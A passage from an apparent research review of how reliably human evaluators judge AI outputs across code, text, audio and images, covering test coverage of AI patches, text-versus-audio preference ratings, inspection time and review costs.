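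Evidence from real projects is mixed too. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. They also cite a study that found many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

Reviewers may have good reason to give explanations little weight. Kaufman and Murali showed programmers assertions, some with a plain-English comment, and even accurate comments didn't significantly improve the programmers' judgments. Comments that left out part of what an assertion required made programmers less accurate than comments that matched it exactly, and more confident than no comment did. Most reviewers prefer to rely on their own reasoning, but the programmers in this experiment did so and accepted half of the incorrect assertions.

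### How much meaning tests can cover

Evaluators can at least run code. Testing the faulty program with a third cinema queue immediately reveals the error, even if the evaluator doesn't understand the code. No similar procedure can find the false premise in an essay. A reader can check a quotation against its source, but has to judge whether it supports the conclusion.

Tests still miss errors. Much of the evidence on how many comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that gives AI systems real problem reports from open-source projects and tests their fixes, or patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an analysis of 251 patches from an early system based on GPT-4, in which 12.75% of the patches were wrong but passed the tests. It also cites a study of three later systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong.

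*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened existing tests by generating plausible but wrong patches and writing new tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about 20%.

These percentages give the share of accepted patches that are wrong, so they are not false acceptance rates. Suppose all correct patches pass and 7.8% of passing patches are wrong. If 500 of 1,000 patches are correct, about 42 of the 500 wrong ones pass, and the false acceptance rate is 8.5%. If 800 are correct, about 68 of the 200 wrong ones pass, and the rate is 34%. A capable model can therefore have few wrong patches among those accepted even when the tests miss many of its wrong patches.

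*SWE-ABS* distinguishes two reasons that tests miss errors in a patch. Some tests never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but check only its superficial behavior. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django, a tool for building websites. A patch changed how the software converts special characters, and the tests confirmed that the converted text looked right. The patch also needed a change elsewhere, because another part of Django uses that text to process web addresses, but no test checked whether that part still worked.

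Passing tests is also weak evidence of qualities that are hard to specify in advance. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, found that maintainers of open-source projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. Maintainers can reject code that works, for example because it is difficult to maintain, so this doesn't mean that half of the patches were wrong. The patches came from AI agents of 2024 and 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback.

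Stricter tests can create the opposite problem by rejecting correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works equally well. Before counting the rejected patches, *SWE-ABS* had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of 500 tasks because those tests depended too closely on one solution.

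Someone has to decide whether the tests used to check code are themselves right. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 tasks that had raised concerns. They set aside 73 because of faults in the tests or the testing setup, most often because the tests checked too little.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies AI reviewers on patches that look plausible but are wrong. AI systems can also write tests, but a person who relies on those tests still has to judge whether they check for the right thing. Kaufman and Murali discuss an assertion meant to check a function that looks for two numbers closer together than a given threshold. The assertion ignored pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as two numbers can be. It also accepted any "no" answer, so a function that always returned "no" would have passed.

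## Whether the medium changes reliability or the standard being applied

When people judge the same words differently in print and in speech, one medium may be making them less reliable, so that they want the same things from an answer but make more mistakes about whether it has them. Or they may be applying a different standard in each medium, as when readers want a thorough answer and listeners want a short one. Developers would need to respond differently in each case, because extra raters average out random mistakes but don't resolve a disagreement about how thorough an answer should be.

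Researchers have found fairly clear examples of changes in both reliability and the standard being applied. In *FriendBench*, Girard and colleagues found a change in reliability. People's sensitivity (d′) to whether two speakers knew each other rose from 0.00 with text to 0.32 with audio and 0.56 with video, while their leaning towards either answer stayed close to zero. The standard can change even within one medium. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and Zheng (2026) had listeners compare pairs of voices speaking the same lines. Listeners chose a synthetic voice over a human actor in 19% of trials when judging which sounded more human, but in 36% when judging which they would rather talk to.

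### The same responses, read and heard

The most direct comparison of text and speech comes from Broukhim and colleagues. They took 100 prompts, each with two AI responses, from PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used a speech synthesizer to read the responses aloud. They randomly assigned people to read or listen. After exclusions, 48 readers and 46 listeners judged up to 20 pairs each, which gave about nine raters per response in each medium. Both groups read any earlier conversation as text, then received the two responses one after the other. They rated each response from 1 to 100 and picked a winner or declared a tie.

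| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for a single rater | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| ICC for the average of about nine raters | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Average time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |
| Average session | 27 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Difficulty, as rated by participants (out of 5) | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Average gap between the two ratings when a rater picked a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |

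Listeners were slightly more consistent than readers, but the difference in ICC was not statistically significant. If the memory argument were right, readers should have been more consistent, although these listeners could replay the clips. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 13 readers would reach the same average ICC, 0.80, as nine listeners. Text would still need slightly less paid time, about 17 minutes per pair compared with 20 for audio.

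Listeners also rated the responses 7.3 points higher on average than the participants in the original conversations had, while readers' ratings were almost the same as the participants'. If every response gains seven points, more of them will reach a fixed pass mark, but the higher-rated response in each pair stays the same.

The smaller rating gap in audio could cause more trouble if a developer counts a pair as decided only when the two ratings differ by, say, at least 25 points. When readers picked a winner, the median gap was 34 points, so most of their choices would count. For listeners it was 20, so the rule would discard more than half of their choices. Listeners spread their ratings a little less widely than readers, but their gap was still smaller after Broukhim and colleagues adjusted for this.

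### Length, order and practice

Longer responses received higher ratings in both media, but length mattered less to listeners. A one-standard-deviation increase in length raised ratings by 4.9 points in text and 3.5 in audio. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners can't see how long a response is or skim it, so they have less chance to treat length as a sign of quality.

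People rated the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first. This recency effect did not differ significantly between the media, so it seems to come from presenting the responses one after the other. Developers can avoid it with short texts by showing them side by side, but people have to listen to spoken answers one at a time. Listeners chose to replay the first clip after hearing the second in 23% of audio trials. Randomizing the order stops recency from favoring either response on average, but it increases disagreement between individual raters.

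Average ratings did not drift over the session in either medium, although people sped up, especially when reading. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that sessions of up to an hour are workable. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because a tired rater can give the same average score while judging individual responses less carefully.

### Different voices

All the results so far come from one synthetic voice with a neutral delivery. Broukhim and colleagues repeated the audio test on 30 of the prompts with three other voices and new listeners. On these prompts, the average gap when people picked a winner was 41.4 points for text and 29.3 for the original voice. Two of the new voices produced gaps similar to the original voice's, at 28.1 and 26.1 points.

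The most expressive voice, whose pitch varied 1.9 times as much as the original's, gave a gap of 36.7. A flat voice may therefore make responses seem more alike than they are. However, the expressive voice came from different software and spoke faster. The difference between its gap and the original's was also not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

In another test, also on 30 prompts, listeners heard the earlier conversation instead of reading it. When one voice read both the user's and the assistant's turns, the gap was 16.5 points, but nearly half of these listeners gave almost the same rating to everything. With a separate voice for each speaker, the gap was 29.1 points, close to the 31.9 for text on the same prompts. Some of the apparent effect of audio may therefore depend on how a developer produces the recordings.

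### Why the panels agreed on only 53 of 100 prompts

Broukhim and colleagues averaged the ratings in each medium to find which response each panel preferred. Readers and listeners preferred the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts (95% confidence interval about 43% to 63%), close to the 50 expected by chance. The researchers conclude that preferences collected from readers may be unsuitable for training systems that speak.

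That conclusion assumes that each panel had a stable preference. The researchers justify averaging the ratings by pointing to the panels' fairly high ICCs. But an ICC measures how consistently people rate all 200 responses, whereas picking a winner depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one panel gives 85 and 83 to the answers to an easy question, and 45 and 43 to the answers to a hard one. Another panel gives 83 and 85, then 43 and 45. The two panels agree almost perfectly about quality but pick different winners for both questions.

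Several of the researchers' other results suggest that the winners were unstable even within one medium.

| Comparison | How often both preferred the same response |
|---|---|
| Reading panel and listening panel | 53% |
| Two random halves of the reading panel (30 prompts) | 54% |
| Two random halves of the listening panel (30 prompts) | 56% |
| One reader and the whole reading panel | 61% |
| One listener and the whole listening panel | 60% |

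The last two figures depended strongly on how similar the responses were. Broukhim and colleagues also had AI models rate every response. In the fifth of prompts where the AI ratings of the two responses were closest, a single human rating matched its own panel's winner 49% of the time for text and 52% for audio, which is about chance. In the fifth where the AI ratings were furthest apart, it matched 78% of the time for text and 76% for audio.

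People can disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated text comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. If so, raters could reach a different verdict in another medium without changing their standard, because they may not have had one.

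The figures for half panels make it possible to estimate how often the full panels should have agreed if the medium made no difference. Half panels are noisier than full ones, so the 54% and 56% need adjusting. If the differences between paired ratings follow bell curves centered on zero, and two panels' differences have a correlation of r, the panels prefer the same response with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

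Agreement of 54% between half panels of readers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, and agreement of 56% between half panels of listeners corresponds to about 0.20. The Spearman-Brown formula gives correlations of 0.24 and 0.33 for full panels. If readers and listeners had the same underlying preferences, the correlation between the two full panels would be √(0.24 × 0.33) = 0.28, and the panels would agree on about 59% of prompts.

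The observed 53% is a little lower, but 59% is well within its confidence interval, so noise could explain nearly all of the disagreement. The 59% estimate is rough because the half-panel figures have wide margins of error and people were less consistent on those 30 prompts than on the full set. Two panels with the same preferences might agree on more than 59% of the full set, in which case a change of standard could explain more of the disagreement.

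### Signs of a real change

Another analysis by Broukhim and colleagues provides better evidence that the medium changed some preferences, because it uses individual ratings and allows for noise, which the simple count of winners does not. They modeled how strongly each person preferred one response to the other, and the model fitted significantly better when the effect of the medium could vary from prompt to prompt. The typical shift was about 13 points in either direction. The shifts canceled out across prompts, so listening did not favor either response overall.

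The panels also preferred different responses on 68% of the 40 prompts where the reply made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the other prompts. Pure noise would push disagreement towards 50% but not beyond it, so the 68% may reflect a real reversal. Listeners may have judged these replies differently because they had to read the earlier conversation and then hear the reply. But 40 prompts is a small sample, and the researchers looked for several such patterns.

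The three prompts with the largest shifts suggest different reasons for disagreement:

- A user asked for an interesting fact about fish. One response gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. One listener complained that the user had asked for only one.
- A user asked for a six-month wrestling storyline. One response told a livelier story but crowned the champion after three months and broke off unfinished. Readers marked it down, 45 to 73, but listeners preferred it, 90 to 73.
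- One film recommendation ended with a stretch of invented dialogue. Readers hardly penalized it, and rated it 68 to the other response's 66. Listeners gave it 34 and the other response 75.

The fish example looks like a change of standard, since both groups could tell how many facts they had received. In the wrestling example, some listeners may have lost track of the months during 72 seconds of narration, which would be a loss of reliability. Readers could easily skip the invented dialogue, but listeners had to sit through it. These are the most extreme of 100 cases, so they illustrate possible causes but don't show how common each one is.

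Participants' written reasons also point towards a change of standard. Listeners more often mentioned the user and whether the response would help, while readers more often mentioned detail.

### An experiment that could separate the two

A follow-up study could recruit two panels of readers and two of listeners for the same prompts, then compare agreement within each medium with agreement between the media. The figures below are invented, but they follow from the formula above.

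| Two reading panels agree | Two listening panels agree | A reading panel and a listening panel agree | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Noise in both media, with the same standard |
| 80% | 60% | 67% | The same standard, but listeners apply it less reliably |
| 80% | 80% | 55% | Each medium has its own standard |

The study would have to be much larger than the original. Even if the researchers knew that noise alone should give 60% agreement, they would need about 400 prompts for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from a true rate of 53%. Larger panels would also help by making each panel's preference more stable. Broukhim and colleagues have released spoken versions of the responses from 3,113 conversations, which the study could use.

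The researchers could also ask each person to repeat some comparisons a few days later, half in the same medium and half in the other. If people reversed their choices much more often after switching media, noise alone could not explain the reversals.

Neither design would show whether listeners had missed the wrestling story's early ending or didn't mind it. To find out, the researchers would need to ask listeners afterwards when the champion was crowned. Those who knew but still gave a high rating would be applying a different standard, while those who didn't know would have missed the error.

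### Asking about specific qualities

An overall rating combines everything a rater cares about. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, instead asked people to rate specific qualities of GPT-4's answers to 80 prompts, both as text and as speech, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Quality | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
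| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. Most of the low scores for length and information came from people who found the answers too long or thought they contained too much information. Raters agreed with one another about as well in both media, so the standard seems to have changed without much loss of reliability. However, nearly all the answers scored close to the maximum for correctness, so the test had too few wrong answers to show whether listeners would miss more errors. The group then collected about 20,000 comparisons from listeners to train models to write for speech. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes later work that uses these data.

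An older experiment, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), had online workers accept or reject an AI system's answers to factual questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Some workers heard the answers without evidence, while others read or heard a sentence or paragraph of evidence from Wikipedia. When the evidence was a paragraph, which took 30 to 40 seconds to listen to, readers were significantly more accurate than listeners. Readers did better with a paragraph than with a sentence, while listeners did best with a sentence.

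Every answer was either right or wrong, so different preferences can't explain this result. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether listeners were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (a lower d′) or just more willing to accept answers.

### The same error, judged more or less harshly

Evaluators can notice the same error in two media and still judge its severity differently. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 students to rate image descriptions from 0 to 100. Each description contained one mistake, such as calling a yellow shirt purple. The students checked it against either the image or a correct written description.

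| Mistake in the description | Average rating, checked against the image | Average rating, checked against text |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 26 |
| Color of clothing | 33 | 38 |
| Age | 53 | 51 |
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 |

(These averages come from the statistical model that Sun and colleagues fitted to the ratings.)

When students saw the image, they rated mistakes about clothing roughly six points worse, but their other ratings hardly changed. The overall order of severity stayed the same. Students also rated faster with the image. This might mean they noticed the mistakes sooner, but they also had only one description to read instead of two.

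In *An investigation into double-marking methods*, Nakatsuhara, Inoue and Taylor (2017) had six trained examiners mark 36 candidates' IELTS English speaking exams live, from video and from audio. Marks from audio were significantly lower on every criterion: fluency, vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. The examiners said that seeing candidates helped them understand what was being said and why someone had paused. These examiners were harsher with audio than with video, whereas Broukhim and colleagues' listeners were more generous than readers. A developer therefore can't correct for audio by adding or subtracting a standard number of points.

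### Whether skill carries over between media

If catching errors is a general skill, a developer could test raters on images and then trust them with audio. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) looked for such a skill by asking 172 people aged 18 to 30 to judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them AI-generated. Each face appeared for 2.75 seconds, about as long as the average voice clip, and people could play each clip only once.

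People were right about 65.5% of the faces and 54.0% of the voices, with average d′ values of 0.85 and 0.20. Those who did well with faces did only slightly better than others with voices. Scores on one task explained about 2% of the variation in scores on the other, and the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). People's tendency to answer "real" was also only weakly related across the two tasks.

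The title's conclusion is probably too strong, because the voice test was so hard that luck strongly affected the scores. If equally skilled people each judged 20 real and 20 cloned voices, their d′ scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.40. The actual figure was 0.45, so stable differences in skill probably account for only about a fifth of the variation. A similar calculation for faces gives a little over half.

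Even if skill with faces and skill with voices were identical, the correlation between the scores would be only about √(0.22 × 0.58) = 0.36. Ivory and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.15, roughly 40% of this maximum. The underlying skills could therefore be moderately related, and a longer or easier voice test would give a better estimate.

Confidence carried over between judging faces and judging voices much more than skill did. Confidence on one task explained 66% of the variation in confidence on the other. People were somewhat more confident when they were right about faces, but their confidence about voices was a slightly worse guide to accuracy than chance. A developer who chose audio raters for their confident, accurate work on images could end up with people who were just as confident about voices but little better than guessing.

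## How much accuracy extra inspection time buys

Evaluators make some mistakes because they run out of time. If most mistakes happen this way, developers can improve accuracy by paying evaluators to inspect outputs for longer. Longer inspection raises the cost but does little to improve accuracy if most mistakes happen because a fake has no visible flaw or a wrong argument is convincing.

A simple way to tell these apart is to compare the error rate under a strict time limit (E₁) with the error rate under no limit (E₂):

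share of mistakes that extra time removes = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁.

If extra inspection time lowers the error rate from 40% to 10%, it removes 75% of the mistakes (30/40). This percentage depends on how strict the time limit is and how hard the material is, so it describes a particular experiment, not a medium as a whole.

### Images: most of the gain comes within ten seconds

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on viewing time. Visitors to a public website judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated, and learned the right answer after each one. The main phase used 149 photographs and 450 images from the generators Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and collected 539,749 responses from 37,568 people. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomly assigned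 each image a viewing limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. Visitors knew the limit in advance and clicked a button to start the countdown.

| Display time | AI images recognized | Real photographs recognized | Viewing time for 1,000 images | Misses per 1,000 AI images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 17 minutes | 280 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.4 hours | 230 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | About 77% | 2.8 hours | 200 |
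| 20 seconds | 82% | About 77% | 5.6 hours | 180 |
| No limit | About 82% | About 77% | Up to the viewer | About 180 |

(The last two columns follow from the display times and the percentages.)

Accuracy on real photographs leveled off by five seconds of viewing, while accuracy on AI images kept rising until about 20 seconds. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell the two apart, rose from about 1.2 at one second to 1.5 at five and 1.65 at 20, so the improvement did not come only from people becoming more willing to call an image AI-generated.

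For AI images, a simple curve matches the error rate at all four time limits to within half a percentage point:

error rate (%) ≈ 18 + 10 × 2^(−(t − 1)/4),

where t is the display time in seconds. The 18 is a floor that more time doesn't lower. The other 10 points are mistakes that people make because they are rushed, and this part halves every four seconds. Extra time therefore removes about 10 of every 28 mistakes on AI images, or 36%. For real photographs the figure is 5 out of 28, or 18%.

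The curve may flatten at the end partly because of impatience, since people with no time limit could answer as quickly as they liked. The images were also harder than average, because Kamali and colleagues picked the AI images for realism from more than 3,000 candidates and excluded from the analysis any image that people identified more than 90% of the time.

The benefit of extra viewing time varied widely between images. People recognized one group scene as AI-generated 27% of the time after one second and 70% after 20. The benefit also depended on the type of flaw. On the harder images, having unlimited time instead of one second improved accuracy by 18% when the image contained a functional flaw, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. The improvement was 11% for both anatomical flaws, such as malformed fingers, and stylistic ones, such as waxy skin. Viewers tend to look at people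 first, and functional flaws often appear in objects away from the main subject.

A crowded picture gives viewers more places to find a flaw but also more to search. Kamali and colleagues compared four types of scene:

| Scene | AI images recognized | Real photographs recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

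The paper's conclusion that accuracy rises with complexity doesn't fit the AI-generated candid groups, which were the most complex scenes but hardly easier to judge than portraits. The figures also combine all the display times, so they can't show whether a crowded scene takes longer to judge than a portrait. A developer would need to know this to set different time limits for each.

*Detect AI-generated faces in a glance?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), an eye-tracking study, tested much shorter viewing times. Thirty-eight people saw 112 faces for between 17 milliseconds and one second. Even at 17 milliseconds, they were right more than 83% of the time about real faces and about fakes from Stable Diffusion. They recognized as fake only about 20% of face swaps and 7% of faces from StyleGAN, an older generator that makes very convincing portraits.

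Longer viewing improved accuracy on the face swaps but lowered it on the StyleGAN faces. When a fake looks more real than a photograph, a longer look can make people surer of the wrong answer, as the model of comparison from memory predicts for a persuasive error. Zhao and colleagues also found that people looked mostly at the nose in every type of image, so extra time is of little use if the signs of a fake are elsewhere.

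### Text: skimming and reading give very different results

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy people lose when they have to skim. They used *QuALITY*, their collection of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,200 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words. Wen and colleagues later used passages from *QuALITY* in their experiment with a three-minute limit.

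Timed readers could study a question and its four possible answers for as long as they liked. They then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and five more seconds to answer after it disappeared. Untimed readers read the whole passage before answering 20 questions about it.

Timed readers got 48.2% right and untimed readers got 91.2%. Extra time therefore cut the error rate from 51.8% to 8.8%, a reduction of 83%, compared with 36% for AI images. The timed score includes lucky guesses. If people who didn't know the answer picked one of the four options at random, timed readers knew the answer to (0.482 − 0.25)/0.75 = 31% of the questions, and untimed readers knew the answer to 88%.

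The gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary questions. The question writers earned a bonus for each question that most timed readers missed but most untimed readers got right, so they had an incentive to write questions that skimming couldn't answer. The untimed readers also helped set the official answers, because Pang and colleagues used the majority answer among those readers and the question's writer. This second problem seems minor, since when three new readers answered each of 367 questions, their majority matched the official answer 93.5% of the time.

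Readers given 45 seconds correctly answered 83.8% of the control questions, which they could answer by searching the text for a detail such as who spoke a particular line. Similarly, an evaluator can quickly check whether a quotation in an AI-written report appears in its source, but checking whether the source as a whole supports the report's conclusion may require reading it in full.

Timed readers' accuracy also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last under the same time limit, probably because they found better ways to search. This 19-point gain is almost twice what viewers of AI images gained from unlimited time. A developer who measures new evaluators in their first hour could therefore blame the time limit for mistakes that training would fix.

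The time that careful reading takes per question also depends on how many questions a reader answers about each passage. The untimed task took 50 to 60 minutes, or about three minutes per question, including some follow-up questions about each one. Someone with only one question would still have to read the whole passage, which takes about 16 minutes at 240 words a minute. Giving one evaluator all the claims that rely on the same source therefore takes much less total time than spreading them among 20 people.

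### Code: slower reviewers find more, but the reason is unclear

Advice on code review often sets a maximum reading speed. Formal inspection became widely known through Fagan's 1976 IBM paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team of about four people studied the code individually, then went through it together in a meeting. For systems software, Fagan suggested planning for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting.

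These figures were for scheduling, and the paper didn't test what happened at other speeds. It also describes an insurance company's program of 4,439 statements, which inspectors covered at 539 statements an hour in code meetings. The design and code inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found eight more per thousand, and six months of use revealed no others, so the inspections caught about 82% of the known errors. One program is little evidence, but it suggests that a safe inspection speed could be several times higher for simple business software than for an operating system.

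In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied the effect of speed more directly, using two sets of 371 and 246 programs whose developers reviewed their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers accounted for the developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found more than half of the defects, so a large minority could remain.

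The best-known figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Smart Bear, which sold the review software Cisco used, analyzed the results. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers should cover fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and those who cover more than 1,000 probably aren't looking at the code at all. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reported the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less.

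The Cisco study measured defects found per thousand lines, but the total number of defects in the code was unknown. A fast review that found every defect could still look careless if the code had few defects per thousand lines.

| Change | Lines | Speed | Defects found per 1,000 lines | Share of defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense new logic | 100 | 300 lines an hour | 50 | 100% |
| The same amount of logic, plus 400 lines of routine renaming | 500 | 1,500 lines an hour | 10 | 100% |

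The second review seems five times worse, but only because the change has more lines. AgileConnection reports that reviewers typically found about 15 defects an hour. If that rate stays the same at every speed, defects per line must fall as speed rises, because

defects per line = (defects per hour) / (lines per hour).

This doesn't prove that speed is harmless. If all the code were equally faulty, reviewers who found fewer defects per line would be missing more of them. But reviewers may also speed up because the code is simple, or slow down to write up a problem they have found. An earlier study, *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), used results from later testing as well as several hundred inspections. Later testing reveals some of the defects that reviewers missed, so it gives a better idea of the share they found.

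### More reviewers and repeated inspections

Developers can also spend more time on code by adding people or inspecting it twice. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested both at Lucent Technologies during the development of a real compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned each of 88 inspections a team size of one, two or four reviewers and either one session or two sessions by separate teams.

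Two reviewers found as many defects per thousand lines as four did, and one reviewer found fewer. A second session helped only when each team had a single reviewer. Going from two reviewers to four took more working hours without a clear benefit. Porter and colleagues didn't know the total number of defects either, but random assignment made it unlikely that one kind of team consistently got simpler code.

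Teams of four should have found more defects in total than teams of two, because their members found about as many each and colleagues rarely found the same ones. The experiment did not show this. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger teams may have dismissed some real defects in their meetings, and that they didn't uncover more new ones there. The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit, because it compared only 13 single-session inspections by teams of four with 26 by teams of two.

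The lack of overlap also made it hard to estimate how many defects remained. A common method estimates the total by multiplying the two reviewers' counts and dividing by the number of defects they both found. If one finds six, the other finds four, and two are the same, the estimate is (6 × 4)/2 = 12. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero. The researchers abandoned the method because of problems like this.

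Porter and colleagues varied the number of people and sessions but not the speed of review, so their results are compatible with the advice to review slowly. Their teams generally followed a company limit of 300 lines over at most two hours. The experiment does suggest that doubling the hours may not noticeably raise the number of defects found. The researchers thought better techniques for finding defects might matter more than how companies organize inspections.

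### Audio and video: playback sets a minimum cost

Because a recording plays at its own pace, the time that an evaluator needs is roughly

time = (number of plays × length of recording) / playback speed + time to decide.

Listening to a one-minute recording in full at normal speed takes at least 60 seconds, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues faced this time constraint when they looked for the shortest useful video clips. An evaluator can stop early after finding a serious error, but one who approves the recording after 30 seconds hasn't heard the other half. Video is slightly more flexible because a viewer can skim its frames. Skimming may reveal a scene that shouldn't be there, but it misses the speech and most of the movement.

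Faster playback lowers the minimum listening time. Playing 1,000 one-minute recordings takes 16.7 hours at normal speed, 11.1 hours at 1.5 times normal speed, and 8.3 hours at double speed. The effect on accuracy is harder to determine. The faster voice that Broukhim and colleagues tested also differed from the original in other ways, so their result can't isolate the effect of speed.

The effect of speeding up speech probably depends on the task. Faster playback shortens pauses and can distort the sound, so someone judging whether a voice is natural needs to hear it at normal speed. Someone checking a simple announcement for a wrong date may lose very little. A complicated argument is riskier to speed up, because faster speech would probably worsen the transient information effect.

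Faster playback can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of recordings contain an error, and that a listener catches 80% of errors at normal speed and 70% at double speed. In the time it takes to hear 1,000 recordings at normal speed, the listener catches 40 of the 50 errors. At double speed, the listener hears 2,000 recordings in the same time and catches 70 of the 100 errors. A developer searching a huge collection for examples of failure should prefer the faster speed. But if a person has to approve every recording before release, double speed lets through 15 faulty recordings per thousand instead of 10.

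### The cost of inspecting a large batch

These rates make it possible to estimate how many hours one person would need to inspect a large batch of outputs in each medium.

| Batch | Pace | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images | 10 seconds each | 2.8 |
| 1,000 questions about long texts | 45 seconds each, by skimming | 12.5 |
| 1,000 questions about long texts | About 2.75 minutes each, with 20 questions per passage | 46 |
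| 1,000 one-minute recordings | Heard once at normal speed | 16.7 |
| 10,000 lines of code | 300 lines an hour | 33 |
| 10,000 lines of code | 200 lines an hour | 50 |

The images would take about a third of an eight-hour day, the recordings two days and the code at least four. Formal team inspection takes far more labor. The median at Lucent was 22 person-hours per thousand lines, including preparation and meetings, or 220 person-hours for 10,000 lines.

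The batches involve different amounts of work. The images require 1,000 separate decisions, while 10,000 lines of code might make up a single program. The hours spent on each batch also don't yield the same accuracy. At ten seconds per image, viewers missed about 20% of AI images, even though their only task was to recognize fakes. At 200 lines an hour, code reviewers may miss almost half of the defects. For the recordings, 16.7 hours is only enough to play every minute once, which leaves no time to replay a doubtful passage or decide on a rating.

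### Why the curves have different shapes

The benefit of extra time seems to depend largely on how much of the output an evaluator can examine in the time allowed. An evaluator can see most of a portrait in one second, though not every detail, so accuracy starts high and soon levels off. In 45 seconds, someone reading at 240 words a minute covers 180 words, or about 5% of an average *QuALITY* passage. Searching helps them choose which 5% to read.

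The earlier example of the podcast with two contradictory dates suggests a simple model. If an evaluator covers a random fraction f of an output and notices everything in that fraction, the chance of catching a flaw in one place is f, but the chance of catching a contradiction between two places is only about f².

| Part of the output covered | Chance of catching a flaw in one place | Chance of catching a contradiction between two places |
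|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 75% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, the second half of an inspection catches three times as many contradictions as the first, whereas for images the first few seconds matter most. A manager who saw that reviewers found few in the first 20 minutes of a 40-minute podcast might conclude that more listening would waste money, even though reviewers would find most of the contradictions in the last 20 minutes. Real evaluators also forget and misunderstand things, so they would do worse than the model at every point.

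The evidence behind these curves is uneven. Kamali and colleagues randomized five display times, enough to show where accuracy levels off for images. Pang and colleagues compared only two conditions, so their results don't show whether five minutes with a passage would bring most of the benefit of a full reading. Reviewers in the Cisco study chose their own speed, and listeners in the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues chose how often to replay a clip, so neither study isolates the effect of time. Researchers could measure it by planting known errors in programs and recordings, then randomly assigning evaluators to different reading speeds or numbers of plays.

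## Fatigue, habituation and rare errors

Experiments on inspection time measure how well people judge one output at a time, but an evaluator may judge thousands over many months, and their reliability could fall for three reasons. Attention declines during a long session (the vigilance decrement). Even fresh evaluators miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect). And people who have seen months of good work from an AI system may begin to approve its outputs with less scrutiny (habituation). A rest break should help with lapses of attention, but it won't change someone's expectation that errors are rare or their trust in a particular system.

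### Lapses during a long session

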